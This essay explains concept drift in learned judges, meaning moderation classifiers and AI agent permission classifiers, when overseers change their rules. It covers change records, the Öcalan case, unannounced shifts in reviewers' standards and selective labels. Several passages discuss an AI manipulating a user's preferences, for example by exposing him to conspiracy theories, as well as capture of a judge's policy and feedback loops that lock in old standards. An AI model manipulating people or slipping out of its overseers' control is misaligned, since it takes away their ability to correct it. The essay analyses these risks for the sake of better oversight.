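# Concept drift in learned judges when overseers' rules and norms change

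## How a learned judge works and why its answers go out of date

A learned judge is a model that predicts the verdict human overseers, including the people who write the rules, would give on a case. Engineers either train it on past human decisions or prompt a general language model with instructions for deciding. Social media companies use learned judges to remove posts, AI developers use them to screen chatbot inputs and outputs, and researchers use them to grade the output of other models. In each case, the judge applies the overseers' standards from some earlier date. Overseers revise those standards when a law, a company policy, or their sense of what is acceptable changes, but the judge keeps applying the old ones. Machine learning researchers call this problem concept drift.

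### Why overseers hand decisions to a model

In content moderation the main reason is volume. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to file a record whenever they restrict a user's content or account. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million of these records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. The records cover only restrictions, so they leave out posts that platforms checked and left up.

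Meta (2026) gives further reasons in its plan to rely less on outside review companies. It wants AI systems to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing tactics. It also expects them to apply its rules more consistently. People will still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays complaints from some Meta staff to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Meta replied that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, but that figure holds only for the rules the testers used to decide what counted as a mistake.

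A newer kind of learned judge answers an AI agent's requests for permission. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, lets a language model run commands on a user's computer and originally asked the user to approve most of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one plainly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also paid less attention as the number of prompts grew, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap between them and the classifier is wide. In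 August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers.

A judge trained on users' clicks could match 97% of them by approving everything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) similarly finds that in 80 of the 290 reports it analyses, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The judge should therefore learn to predict the decisions people make when they actually look at the case, which are much rarer than clicks.

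### From written rule to trained model

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work at Spotify, describes the four steps usually used to build a moderation judge. Policy staff write a rule. They or their colleagues turn it into annotation guidelines detailed enough for a reviewer to apply to a particular post. Human annotators then label thousands of examples under those guidelines. Finally, engineers train a model on these examples, adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels.

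At the start of this process, the rule has a date. A policy version is the text of the rules and enforcement guidance in force between two dates, so a reviewer can look up which version applies. The date is usually lost at the third step, as in the dataset used in *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022). It holds 256,173 reader comments from a large German newspaper, posted between November 2018 and June 2020, of which moderators rejected 16,850. Each row contains an identifier, the time of posting, the text, the moderator's decision and the comment's length, but not the guidelines the moderator was following. Someone with the newspaper's old guidelines could work those out from the time of posting, but the paper's classifiers could not, because their only input was the words and word pairs in each comment. If the newspaper changed its standards during those twenty months,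 a model trained on the whole period would learn a blend of the old and new standards.

Training sets that mix labels from old and new guidelines are probably common. Palla and colleagues note that organisations revise their guidelines but often find it impractical to relabel existing data. A training set can then contain two nearly identical posts with opposite labels, each correct when an annotator assigned it.

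The fourth step removes the rule itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier never receives the policy, but infers one from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. The result is a trained-in policy, a rule the judge has learned from labelled examples and does not read when it decides. Because the model doesn't store this rule as text that someone could edit, changing the policy requires new labels and new training, and a large platform may need several rounds of both. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), an account of Facebook's systems, describes three options for the company: introducing the new policy slowly, introducing it quickly and accepting mistakes, or relying heavily on human reviewers in the meantime.

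### Supplying the policy at the moment of decision

The alternative is a supplied policy, a rule that the judge receives as text along with the case. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it. *AdaGuard* (2026) applies the same design to the behaviour of AI agents. Its policy is an ordered list of plain-language rules, each with an identifier, and the verdict identifies the rules that the agent broke. An identifier has no meaning outside the list, so what "rule 3" forbids can change without any retraining. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, describes an everyday use of this approach, a tool that compares posts with the intent of each community's written rules and flags or removes suspected violations, as the moderators choose. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities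 by August 2026.

Anthropic's permission judge also belongs in this group. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its prompt combines a fixed template with three parts that users can edit: which systems to trust, which actions to block, and which exceptions to allow. A company can forbid something new by adding a line.

A supplied policy has a date, so anyone can check which version the judge received, but the judge's answers can still go out of date. Someone has to edit the text, and reviewers' sense of what is acceptable can change without anyone doing so. The judge's verdicts also depend on its own training. OpenAI trained its internal version by rewarding it for matching judgments that human experts made at a particular time. Judges that read the policy often keep their verdict when the policy changes. In one test in *LPG* (2026), a specialised guard model switched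 to "safe" only 36% of the time after the researchers deleted the rule a case had violated.

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading models, and that reasoning over every item takes a lot of computation. It therefore uses the older design alongside the newer one, with small, fast classifiers selecting the content that the slower model reviews. If the policy changes to forbid some kind of content that the classifiers have not learned to select, the slower model never receives it, even if its instructions are up to date.

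### Concept drift, changed cases and changed shares

Let x stand for a case, including everything the overseers would look at, and y for a verdict. P_t(x) describes which cases arrive at time t. P_t(y|x) is the probability that the overseers at time t would give verdict y on case x. It is a probability because reviewers disagree, and nine out of ten might remove a post that the tenth would leave up. Concept drift means that this second quantity changes for at least some cases:

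P_t(y|x) ≠ P_{t+1}(y|x)

Much of the literature uses "concept drift" more broadly. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) and *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) both count any change in the joint distribution P(x, y). Since P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x), this definition includes a change in which cases arrive, even if the right answer to each stays the same. Both papers call that "virtual" drift and reserve "real" or "actual" drift for a change in P(y|x). Limiting "concept drift" to changes in P(y|x) is more useful to someone maintaining a judge, because the two changes call for different repairs. When only the cases change, the old labels remain correct and the judge needs additional ones. When P(y|x) changes, some of the old labels become wrong, and training on them does harm.

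Gama and colleagues illustrate the difference between real drift and a change in the cases with a person who reads property news while looking for a flat. If a new editor changes the writing style, the articles look different, but those about homes are still relevant. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, articles about homes stop being relevant and articles about holiday lets become relevant, even though the news has not changed. In comment moderation, Justen and colleagues' examples of real drift are a new regulation on hate speech and a manager's decision to raise the threshold for restricting comments. New insults and new targets of abuse are changes in the cases, as was much of the change in newspaper comments when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Classifiers trained on earlier comments did sharply worse on the new ones, which suggests that a judge can lose accuracy without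 any change in the rules.

The share of violations can change as well, and this is easy to mistake for concept drift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines this as a change in P(y) but not in P(x|y), so violations become more or less common but look the same as before. The paper points out that P(y|x) may still change. Suppose a classifier relies on one phrase that appears in 30% of violating posts and 3% of permitted ones. When violations are 5% of all posts, a post with the phrase has a 34% chance of being a violation (0.015 / 0.0435). When violations rise to 20%, the chance is 71% (0.06 / 0.084). The overseers would still judge every post as they did before. The phrase is only part of what they would read, and it is now stronger evidence that the whole post is a violation. This is why x has to mean the whole case. If the full text settles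 the verdict, a change in the share of violations does not change that verdict.

A new policy version can cause concept drift by adding labels, shifting the boundaries between existing labels, or changing the outcome for the same kind of content. *Case as Judge* (2026), which describes a moderation system that consults a library of stored cases, allows for all three. The affected cases are those whose right answer differs between the old version and the new, and there may be none if the writers only tidied the wording. Concept drift can also occur without a new version, when reviewers grow stricter under an unchanged text. The incoming cases will not reveal this drift. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that software can detect a change in the cases themselves without labels, but finding a change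 in the right answers typically takes fresh labelled data.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also varies in timing. In sudden drift, a new standard replaces the old one at a single moment, as when a platform's revised policy takes effect. In the Facebook account, a policy change may move an advert for solar panels, or a non-political group's advert calling for action on climate change, into a different category from one day to the next.

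In gradual drift, the old and new standards coexist while the new one applies to a growing share of decisions. The reader of property news might start reading about holiday homes but keep returning to articles about flats for some weeks. Overseers would show the same pattern if some review teams adopted new guidance earlier than others, and until the rest caught up, the right answer to a case would depend on who reviewed it. Cerqueira and colleagues distinguish this from incremental drift, in which a single standard changes continuously.

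In recurring drift, an earlier state returns. *EventMapper* (2020) describes a system that searches social media for reports of landslides. Every October and November, it has to deal with Americans writing about landslide election victories. Strictly speaking, this is a change in the cases, since a post about an election was never a report of a landslide. But for a classifier that relies on the word "landslide", the effect is as if the word's meaning changed and then changed back. A rule that applied only during election campaigns would produce recurring drift in the full sense. Deleting the old judge after each change would then be wasteful, because its answers would become right again.

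### How a small fall in agreement hides a large failure

Suppose a learned judge answers yes or no to 100,000 permission requests a day and agrees with the overseers on 95% of them. The overseers then change a rule, which reverses the right answer on 2% of requests, but the judge stays the same.

The judge is still right 95% of the time on the 98% of requests that the change doesn't affect. On the other 2%, it keeps giving the old answers. Since there are only two possible verdicts and the correct one has flipped, it is now right only by accident, on the requests it used to get wrong. Its agreement on the affected 2% therefore drops from 95% to 5%, and its overall agreement becomes 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932.

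| Requests | Number per day | Correct before the change | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 98,000 | 93,100 | 93,100 |
| Affected | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 |
| All | 100,000 | 95,000 (95%) | 93,200 (93.2%) |

The headline figure has fallen by 1.8 percentage points, which a busy team could easily attribute to an unusual week. The drop represents 1,800 extra errors a day, all on the requests that the overseers changed the rule to address.

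The calculation assumes that the judge was as accurate on the affected requests as on the rest. It may have been less accurate, because rule changes often concern borderline cases, where judges tend to be weaker. If it had been right on only 80% of the affected requests, its agreement on them would fall to 20%, adding 1,200 errors a day and leaving overall agreement at 93.8%. This would do less harm, but the smaller drop in overall agreement would also be harder to notice.

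A high overall score can hide how many violations a judge misses, even when no rule has changed. In the reports that Trujillo and colleagues examined, YouTube gave its automated moderation of user content an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15%, meaning that the system caught only 0.15% of actual violations. If both figures describe the same set of cases, violations made up about 1% or less of that set, so the system could miss nearly all of them and still be right almost every time.

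## Establishing what changed and whether the judge should follow it

Before anyone retrains a judge or edits its instructions, they need to know what the overseers changed, when, and whether the overseers had the authority to change it. Organisations lose track of this more easily than one might expect, and Meta is a well-documented example.

### A dated record of changes

Turkey imprisoned Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), in 1999. Meta, then called Facebook, listed him as a dangerous individual and removed posts supporting him. In 2017, partly because of international concern about his solitary confinement, the company wrote an internal exception that let users discuss the prison conditions of people on the list. In 2018 it moved its reviewers to a new system and forgot to carry the exception over, according to *Öcalan's isolation* (2021), a ruling by the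 Oversight Board, the independent body that hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions. The text remained in a training annex, where reviewers were unlikely to find it.

In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan and urged readers to talk about ending his isolation. Software flagged the post, a moderator removed it, and a second moderator agreed with the first. Meta's staff found the missing exception only when the user appealed to the Board and they had to justify the removal. By then reviewers had worked without the exception for about three years. Meta told the Board that it could not determine how many posts reviewers had wrongly removed during that time. It also kept no error rates for individual rules or exceptions.

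Reviewers' decisions often become training labels, so a mistake like this can spread to a learned judge. A judge trained on the removals from those three years could have agreed with the reviewers every time and still been wrong under the company's own rules. The Board recommended that Meta exclude such errors from its classifiers' training data where necessary and add examples that reflect the exception. Meta declined, explaining that its automated systems are trained on reviewers' answers to a series of guiding questions, whereas the lost exception belonged to supplementary material.

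This explanation is incomplete, because Meta also wrote that the supplementary material makes reviewers' decisions more accurate. If a reviewer who knew the exception would have answered "no" to a question about support, and a reviewer who didn't know it answered "yes", then losing the exception changed the training labels. Meta is right only if the exception affected the final decision to remove a post but none of the recorded answers, and its reply includes no data on this.

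A change record would have made the loss much easier to notice. A useful entry contains the old and new wording, the person or body that adopted the change, and the reason for it. It also gives separate dates for the rule's adoption, the reviewers' training, the start of enforcement and the judge's update, which rarely fall on the same day. Meta, for instance, trains reviewers during the two weeks before it publishes and enforces a change. Some reviewers may start applying the new rule early, so labels from that fortnight should be flagged. Each verdict should carry the identifier of the clause behind it. Meta could have started from those identifiers when the Board asked about wrongful removals. Whenever the organisation moves to a new system, someone can check each entry in the record against what reviewers and the judge receive.

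### Comparing two policy versions

An amendment to the rule text is the easiest change to establish. The evidence is the two texts and the date the new one replaced the old. The amendment has authority if the people entitled to set the rules adopted it.

New enforcement guidance changes how reviewers should read a rule without changing its text. Evidence of it is in internal manuals, training material and answers to reviewers' queries. Guidance has authority when it comes from the staff responsible for the rule and stays within what the text allows. If a team leader's note contradicts the text, the rule writers have to decide which one applies. The Öcalan exception was valid guidance that hardly any reviewer could see, and it had more authority than three years of contrary decisions.

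To list the affected cases, a maintainer pairs up the clauses of the old and new versions and works out which facts would lead to different verdicts. For the Öcalan exception, the old version is the rule as reviewers applied it from 2018 to 2021, and the new version is the same rule with the exception restored. Going by the Board's description of the guidance, the comparison looks roughly like this:

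| Post about a person on Meta's list | Exception missing | Exception restored | Affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges debate about his prison conditions | Remove | Keep | Yes |
| Calls for his release in a plea for peace | Remove | Keep | Yes |
| Calls for his release, with no other context | Remove | Remove | No |
| Praises his violent acts | Remove | Remove | No |
| Reports neutrally on his trial | Keep | Keep | No |

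Restoring the exception loosens the rule, since every affected case moves from "remove" to "keep". A keyword search isn't enough to find these cases. As the two rows about his release show, it would return both affected and unaffected posts, and someone would have to read them to tell which are which.

In June 2021 Meta added definitions of "praise", "support" and "representation" to this policy. A new definition can change verdicts under every clause that uses the word, even if the clause's wording stays the same. Because clauses overlap, a changed clause doesn't always change the verdict. A post that urges debate about Öcalan's prison conditions and also recruits for the PKK should be removed under either version of the policy, so it isn't an affected case. The maintainer therefore has to compare final verdicts as well as individual clauses.

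Using these descriptions, the maintainer searches the stored cases for likely matches and asks reviewers who know both versions to decide a sample under each. The maintainer then multiplies the proportion of verdicts that differ by the number of such cases arriving each day to estimate how many the judge will get wrong daily if nobody updates it. The same method works for a permission judge. If a company restricts its coding agents to an approved list of software packages, the affected cases are requests to install anything else, except those that another rule already blocked.

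### Changes that nobody announces

Reviewers can also change how they decide while the text and the guidance stay the same. The most direct way to detect this is to give people the same case twice. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. Each wave contained six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, but participants didn't know it would return.

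The average score rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no real change. Given how much the participants varied, the study would have needed about 200 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size.

Between the waves, the researchers fitted an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second. Participants rated these ideas 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. After the researchers subtracted each participant's change on the repeated idea, the difference became −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. That interval includes both zero and the original 0.29, so it is unclear from these data whether the evaluator helped.

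The correction may also be wrong. Participants rated the published ideas well above the AI-generated ones, and reading six weaker ideas in the first wave may have made the published one look better in the second. If that contrast raised its score, subtracting the increase from the AI ideas' scores would be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues mention this kind of adaptation and say their design could not isolate it.

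Their firmer result is that a participant's two scores for the same idea agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (1 would mean perfect agreement). One person's score had to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person had changed their mind. The weights participants gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria did not change significantly. One reviewer reversing one decision is therefore very weak evidence of a new standard, and someone maintaining a judge needs many reviewers and many repeated cases to detect a shift.

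An earlier study, *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), observed graders' standards changing within a single session. Nine practitioners graded a language model's attempts to pick out well-known names from tweets, so that they could build automatic checks for its outputs. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to pass answers that were mostly proper nouns. The study calls this criteria drift.

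The participants had up to 40 minutes with the tool and were still working out what they wanted, so their behaviour may not carry over to experienced moderators with a written rule. The authors suspect that more time would not have helped participants settle on criteria, because they were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades, so labels can apparently stay the same after the grader's opinion has changed.

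Practice can change people's answers too. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label attempts at social influence in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. On the second attempt, the psychologists and communication experts listed an average of 3.27 possible consequences per dialogue, up from 2.28. The average for the adolescents, parents and teachers barely changed (2.45 to 2.51). The researchers attribute the change mainly to growing competence, since the later answers were generally more detailed and took less time. They also found that the change affected the performance of language models trained on the labels.

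That reading is plausible for the experts, but agreement between annotators about which influence techniques a dialogue contained barely rose, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If everyone had been getting closer to a correct reading, agreement might have risen more. A question-and-answer session after the first round may also explain part of the change.

It is unclear whether the judge should follow an unwritten shift like this. Experienced reviewers may be applying the rule better than they used to, and then the judge should follow them. They may also have moved away from the rule, as Meta's reviewers did when they lost the Öcalan exception. The maintainer can't tell which happened from the labels alone, so they have to take examples to the people who write the rules. The rule writers can turn the new practice into guidance or tell reviewers to return to the old one, and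 the maintainer adds the dated decision to the change record.

A change of reviewers can look like a change of standard. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined for the third round of labelling and marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Agreement in that round fell to 0.39. The pooled rate was about 40%, compared with 27% for the returning pair, so a judge trained on the pooled labels would learn a stricter standard than either original annotator held. Staffing records can help identify this kind of shift, as can checking whether the returning reviewers' labels also changed. The shift has no authority unless the organisation chose new reviewers to bring in a different view, because hiring someone does not amend a rule.

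The judge shouldn't follow changes caused by fatigue or inconsistency either. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped fewer dangerous commands as the prompts piled up, but they probably hadn't come to think such commands were safe. Fatigue should build up during a session and ease after a break, while a real change of standard would last until the next day. Ordinary inconsistency has no direction, so reversals from "keep" to "remove" should be about as common as reversals the other way.

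Lower agreement between labels made further apart in time doesn't necessarily mean that standards changed. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), chance-corrected agreement on the sentiment of tweets was 0.98 when annotators labelled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. However, annotators who finish within a minute of each other may be sitting in the same room. The long gaps were also more common in later batches, when academic pressure led people to spread out their work, and haste or tiredness could explain some of the difference.

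The two studies in which people judged the same items again, by Zhang and colleagues and by Markiewicz and colleagues, mostly cover a few weeks, so they offer little evidence about slower changes in what a society finds acceptable, which may take years.

A change in the cases being judged can also look like a change in the standard, as the German newspaper comments show. Justen and colleagues trained a classifier on the first year of comments, up to November 2019, and tested it on each of the following months. Its F1 score, which combines the share of rejected comments it finds with the share of its flags that are correct, dropped from 0.655 in November 2019 to 0.473 in June 2020. The word "corona", which was absent from the training data, appeared 3,019 times in the comments from March and April 2020.

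A second test supports the view that new topics caused most of the decline. The researchers divided the comments into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. Classifiers trained on earlier blocks lost up to 0.31 on later ones, but those trained on later blocks lost little or nothing on earlier ones. If moderators had reversed their standards, the later classifiers should have failed on the earlier comments too. Since the data don't include the moderators' guidelines, a smaller change in the rules remains possible.

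### Which changes the judge should follow

The argument for having the judge follow the overseers immediately is that they otherwise lose control over it. Suppose a company's security team learns at noon that attackers have planted malicious code in a popular software package, and forbids its coding agents to install it. If the judge keeps approving the package until its next retraining six weeks later, it is applying a policy the team has already abandoned. The team is still nominally in charge, but its decision has no effect on what the judge approves during those six weeks.

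*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises the problem by modelling an AI system whose user has a changing state of mind, θ. In state θ, the user would give the score R_θ(s, a, s′) to an action a that is taken in situation s and leads to situation s′. A system that holds to the user's original wishes maximises the sum of R_θ0 over all steps, where θ0 is the user's initial state. A system that follows the user's present wishes maximises the sum of R_θt over all steps, where θt is the user's state at step t.

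One of their examples complicates the argument from control. Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her present wish is clear, but she gave the earlier instruction to bind her later self. An organisation can handle this better by agreeing in advance how it will change its rules, for example by requiring two signatures. The judge then follows changes made through that procedure and ignores a manager's informal remarks.

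The opposing view is that some lag is useful, first because it protects against whim. Suppose a newspaper attacks a platform on Monday over a satirical post, and a manager tells reviewers to remove all satire about the politician concerned. On Thursday the legal department reverses the instruction. A judge that retrains every night on reviewers' decisions would have learned the manager's rule by Tuesday, and a week's delay would have prevented that. But the same delay would have let agents install the malicious package for a week. A waiting period makes sense for changes that nobody has formally adopted, if the overseers have a quick route for emergencies. A slow retraining schedule delays all changes alike, including urgent ones.

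Lag might also protect against capture, in which someone gains control of the rules and uses them for their own ends. For example, an employee who can edit a permission judge's policy might add their own server to the list of trusted systems. A judge that reads the policy would accept the server immediately. If edits took effect a day later and the other overseers received a notice, they would have a chance to stop the change, provided someone read the notice.

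The argument is much weaker when the people properly in charge adopt a rule that others regard as capture. A judge cannot tell capture from a lawful decision that many people dislike. BusinessWorld's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* describes one such decision, Meta's 2025 removal of its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill. Engineers who deliberately left an old judge running in such a case would be replacing the overseers' views with their own. They may have good moral reasons to object, but secretly keeping an outdated judge is a poor way to do so.

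The last argument for lag is that reviewers may have begun to copy the judge. Suppose the judge denies a certain kind of request that 80 out of 100 reviewers, deciding alone, would now approve. The review tool shows them the judge's denial first, and half of those 80 defer to it, leaving only 40 approvals. If the judge learns the majority answer, it will keep denying these requests, and the next group of reviewers will see the same denial, so the old standard survives even though most reviewers no longer hold it.

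Waiting does not help here because the reviewers are copying the old judge. Having them decide before they see its verdict does help. The risk of copying is therefore a reason to distrust some of the labels, but it gives little reason to wait.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this loop as one AI system and N − 1 people trying to estimate the same quantity. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight of λ1, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ2 relative to their own. People treat the AI as an independent source even though its estimate already includes theirs, so they count their own views twice. Each time a belief passes from the AI to all the people and back, its weight is multiplied by (N − 1)λ1λ2. If this product is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the probability of converging on the truth is zero,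 and the group becomes confident in a false answer.

With 100 people, λ1 and λ2 need only be slightly above 0.1 for lock-in, assuming that the AI gives each person the same weight however large the group is. If a judge learned from the average reviewer, each reviewer's weight would be 1/(N − 1), and the product would reduce to λ2. Lock-in would then require reviewers to trust the judge more than themselves. The 100 reviewers in the example above got stuck even though they deferred to the judge less than that, because the judge learned only the majority answer and discarded the 40 approvals.

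The empirical evidence for lock-in is mixed. Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their opinions. On all four topics tested, the group converged on an extreme view. The researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, so the result shows that this feedback loop can produce such convergence, but not that real people behave this way.

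They also analysed 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward at each of three model updates. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant decline. They call the evidence early-stage, and chatbot users differ from professional reviewers.

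Carroll and colleagues also warn that a system rewarded for satisfying people's present wishes can gain by changing those wishes. In their example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once he believes the theories he rates each further exposure at +100, so by the third step the total rating is positive. Holding to his original wishes is no safer if Bob already believed the theories when the system learned what he wanted, because the system would then try to keep him believing them. They add that periodic retraining might not change this, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

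A learned judge that only predicts verdicts has no comparable incentive, since its training doesn't reward it for changing reviewers' minds. But its maintainers could create one by accident if they tried several versions and kept whichever agreed best with reviewers who had seen its verdicts. This would tend to select the most persuasive version.

Some researchers would like AI systems to anticipate changes in values. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that merely following people's values as they evolve still tends to reinforce the status quo. The researchers trained language models on texts from each of nine centuries to stand in for the people of the time, then compared methods that follow current preferences with methods that project past trends forward. On the test that rewarded closeness to future values, a method that simply followed current preferences scored best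 (31.7, against 31.3 for the best projection method). The researchers describe the results as exploratory and acknowledge that their stand-ins had limited ability to reflect historical values. Projection also raises a problem of authority for a learned judge, because no overseer has adopted the projected rule.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of handling changing preferences and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their most cautious proposal allows the system to take an action only if the person would prefer it to inaction in every state of mind they might reach. In Bob's case, that leaves only inaction. While overseers consider whether to adopt an unwritten shift, however, a permission judge can keep deciding the requests on which the old and new standards agree and pass the others to a person. If the shift affects 2% of 100,000 daily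 requests, people would have to decide 2,000 a day until the overseers adopt or reject the new standard.

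## Tightened and loosened rules and the different errors of an outdated judge

The judge in the running example gets 1,900 of the 2,000 affected requests wrong each day, whether the overseers tightened or loosened the rule. It approves things that the new rule forbids after a tightening and refuses things that the new rule allows after a loosening. Errors after a tightening tend to go unnoticed because nobody is notified when a forbidden post stays up, whereas people whose posts are removed usually find out and can complain.

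### Who bears each error and who notices it

Suppose a platform bans adverts for a diet pill after several poisonings. Its judge learned from examples in which reviewers had accepted such adverts, so it lets 1,900 of them through every day. Readers who buy the pill are at risk, and few of them will know that the advert broke a rule. The advertiser may know, but has no reason to complain. The platform can take the adverts down once it discovers the mistake, but that won't help readers who have already been poisoned.

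Some readers will report the adverts, but only if they know or suspect that a rule forbids them. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), nearly half of respondents in a programme for users who had broken a rule said they hadn't known about the rule. Other readers are probably no better informed, especially about a new rule. Reports also come late. Ortutay (2025), in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*, quotes Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, as saying that content has done most of its harm by the time someone has reported it and a reviewer has looked at it. *LiSA* (2026), which describes a guardrail that learns from users' corrections, treats them as sparse, irregular and sometimes wrong.

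A suspicious post may never reach a reviewer. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the company uses language models to remove some content from review queues when it is highly confident that the content breaks no rule. This saves reviewers' time, but an outdated model could be just as confident that the newly banned adverts are allowed, because it learned the old rule well.

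Suppose the platform instead lifts a ban on adverts for home blood tests, and the judge keeps blocking 1,900 a day. The advertisers lose sales, but they can see the refusals and have a reason to appeal. If they appeal one refusal in ten, the platform receives 190 appeals a day. It can restore the adverts, which ends most of the harm. A reviewer also decides each appeal, and that decision can become a training label.

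The label from an appeal is useful only if the reviewer applies the new rule. In the Öcalan case, a second moderator agreed with the wrongful removal. People who appeal may also differ from people who don't, for instance in how well they write the language of the appeal form. Appeals are therefore better for detecting a problem than for measuring its size.

The two directions also have different effects on a platform's usual statistics. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of removed content that really broke the rules, which the company estimates from a sample of removals. Prevalence, as Facebook (2019) explains it, is the share of all views that went to violating content. The company estimates it by labelling a sample of what users saw, including posts that nobody detected or reported. Suppose the judge in the running example blocks 10,000 requests a day, and 9,000 of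 those blocks were right before the change. Counting requests instead of views, the two statistics would move like this:

| | Before the change | After a tightening | After a loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks that are right | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) | 9,100 of 10,000 (91%) | 7,100 of 10,000 (71%) |
| Allowed requests that break the rule | 4,000 of 90,000 (4.4%) | 5,900 of 90,000 (6.6%) | 3,900 of 90,000 (4.3%) |

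Precision rises after the tightening because the judge had been wrongly blocking 100 of the affected requests, and the new rule makes those blocks correct. A team that watched only precision would see a small improvement on the day the judge began to miss 1,900 more violations. The loosening is much harder to overlook, since it makes nearly three in ten blocks wrong. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that its proactive rate, the share of removed content that it found before users reported it, has a similar limitation because it leaves out whatever the company missed.

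### Selective labels

The underlying problem, which researchers call selective labels, is that earlier decisions determine which cases receive a label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court wants a model that predicts whether a defendant would miss the trial or commit another crime if released. Its records contain that outcome only for defendants whom earlier courts released, so nobody knows what the detained ones would have done. Medicine has an older name for a closely related problem, verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for selected patients.

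*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the case in which a model's own score decides who gets a label. The model θ gives case x a score f_θ(x), and the decision-maker sees the true answer y only if

f_θ(x) ≥ τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. For a lender, the cases above the threshold are the applicants who get a loan. For a content judge, x is a post, the score measures how likely the post is to break a rule, and the cases above the threshold are the ones it blocks or passes to a person.

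After a rule is tightened, the judge gives newly forbidden posts low scores because reviewers used to accept them, so the posts fall below τ and nobody reviews them. If engineers then retrain the judge on the reviewed cases, the training set contains no examples of the new violation, and the next version also gives these posts low scores. Over thirty days the judge makes 57,000 such errors, none of which produces a label that could correct it. Loosening a rule would produce 5,700 appeals over the same period.

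A common correction for unrepresentative samples is to give more weight to the kinds of case that people rarely label. If reviewers see one in a hundred posts of some kind, each labelled post counts a hundred times. This fails when reviewers see none, because there are no labels to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the model has all the information the human decision-makers had. They propose using the consistency of experts' past decisions to make up for some of the missing labels. That would work poorly after a rule is tightened, because the new rule overturns the reviewers' consistent past approvals.

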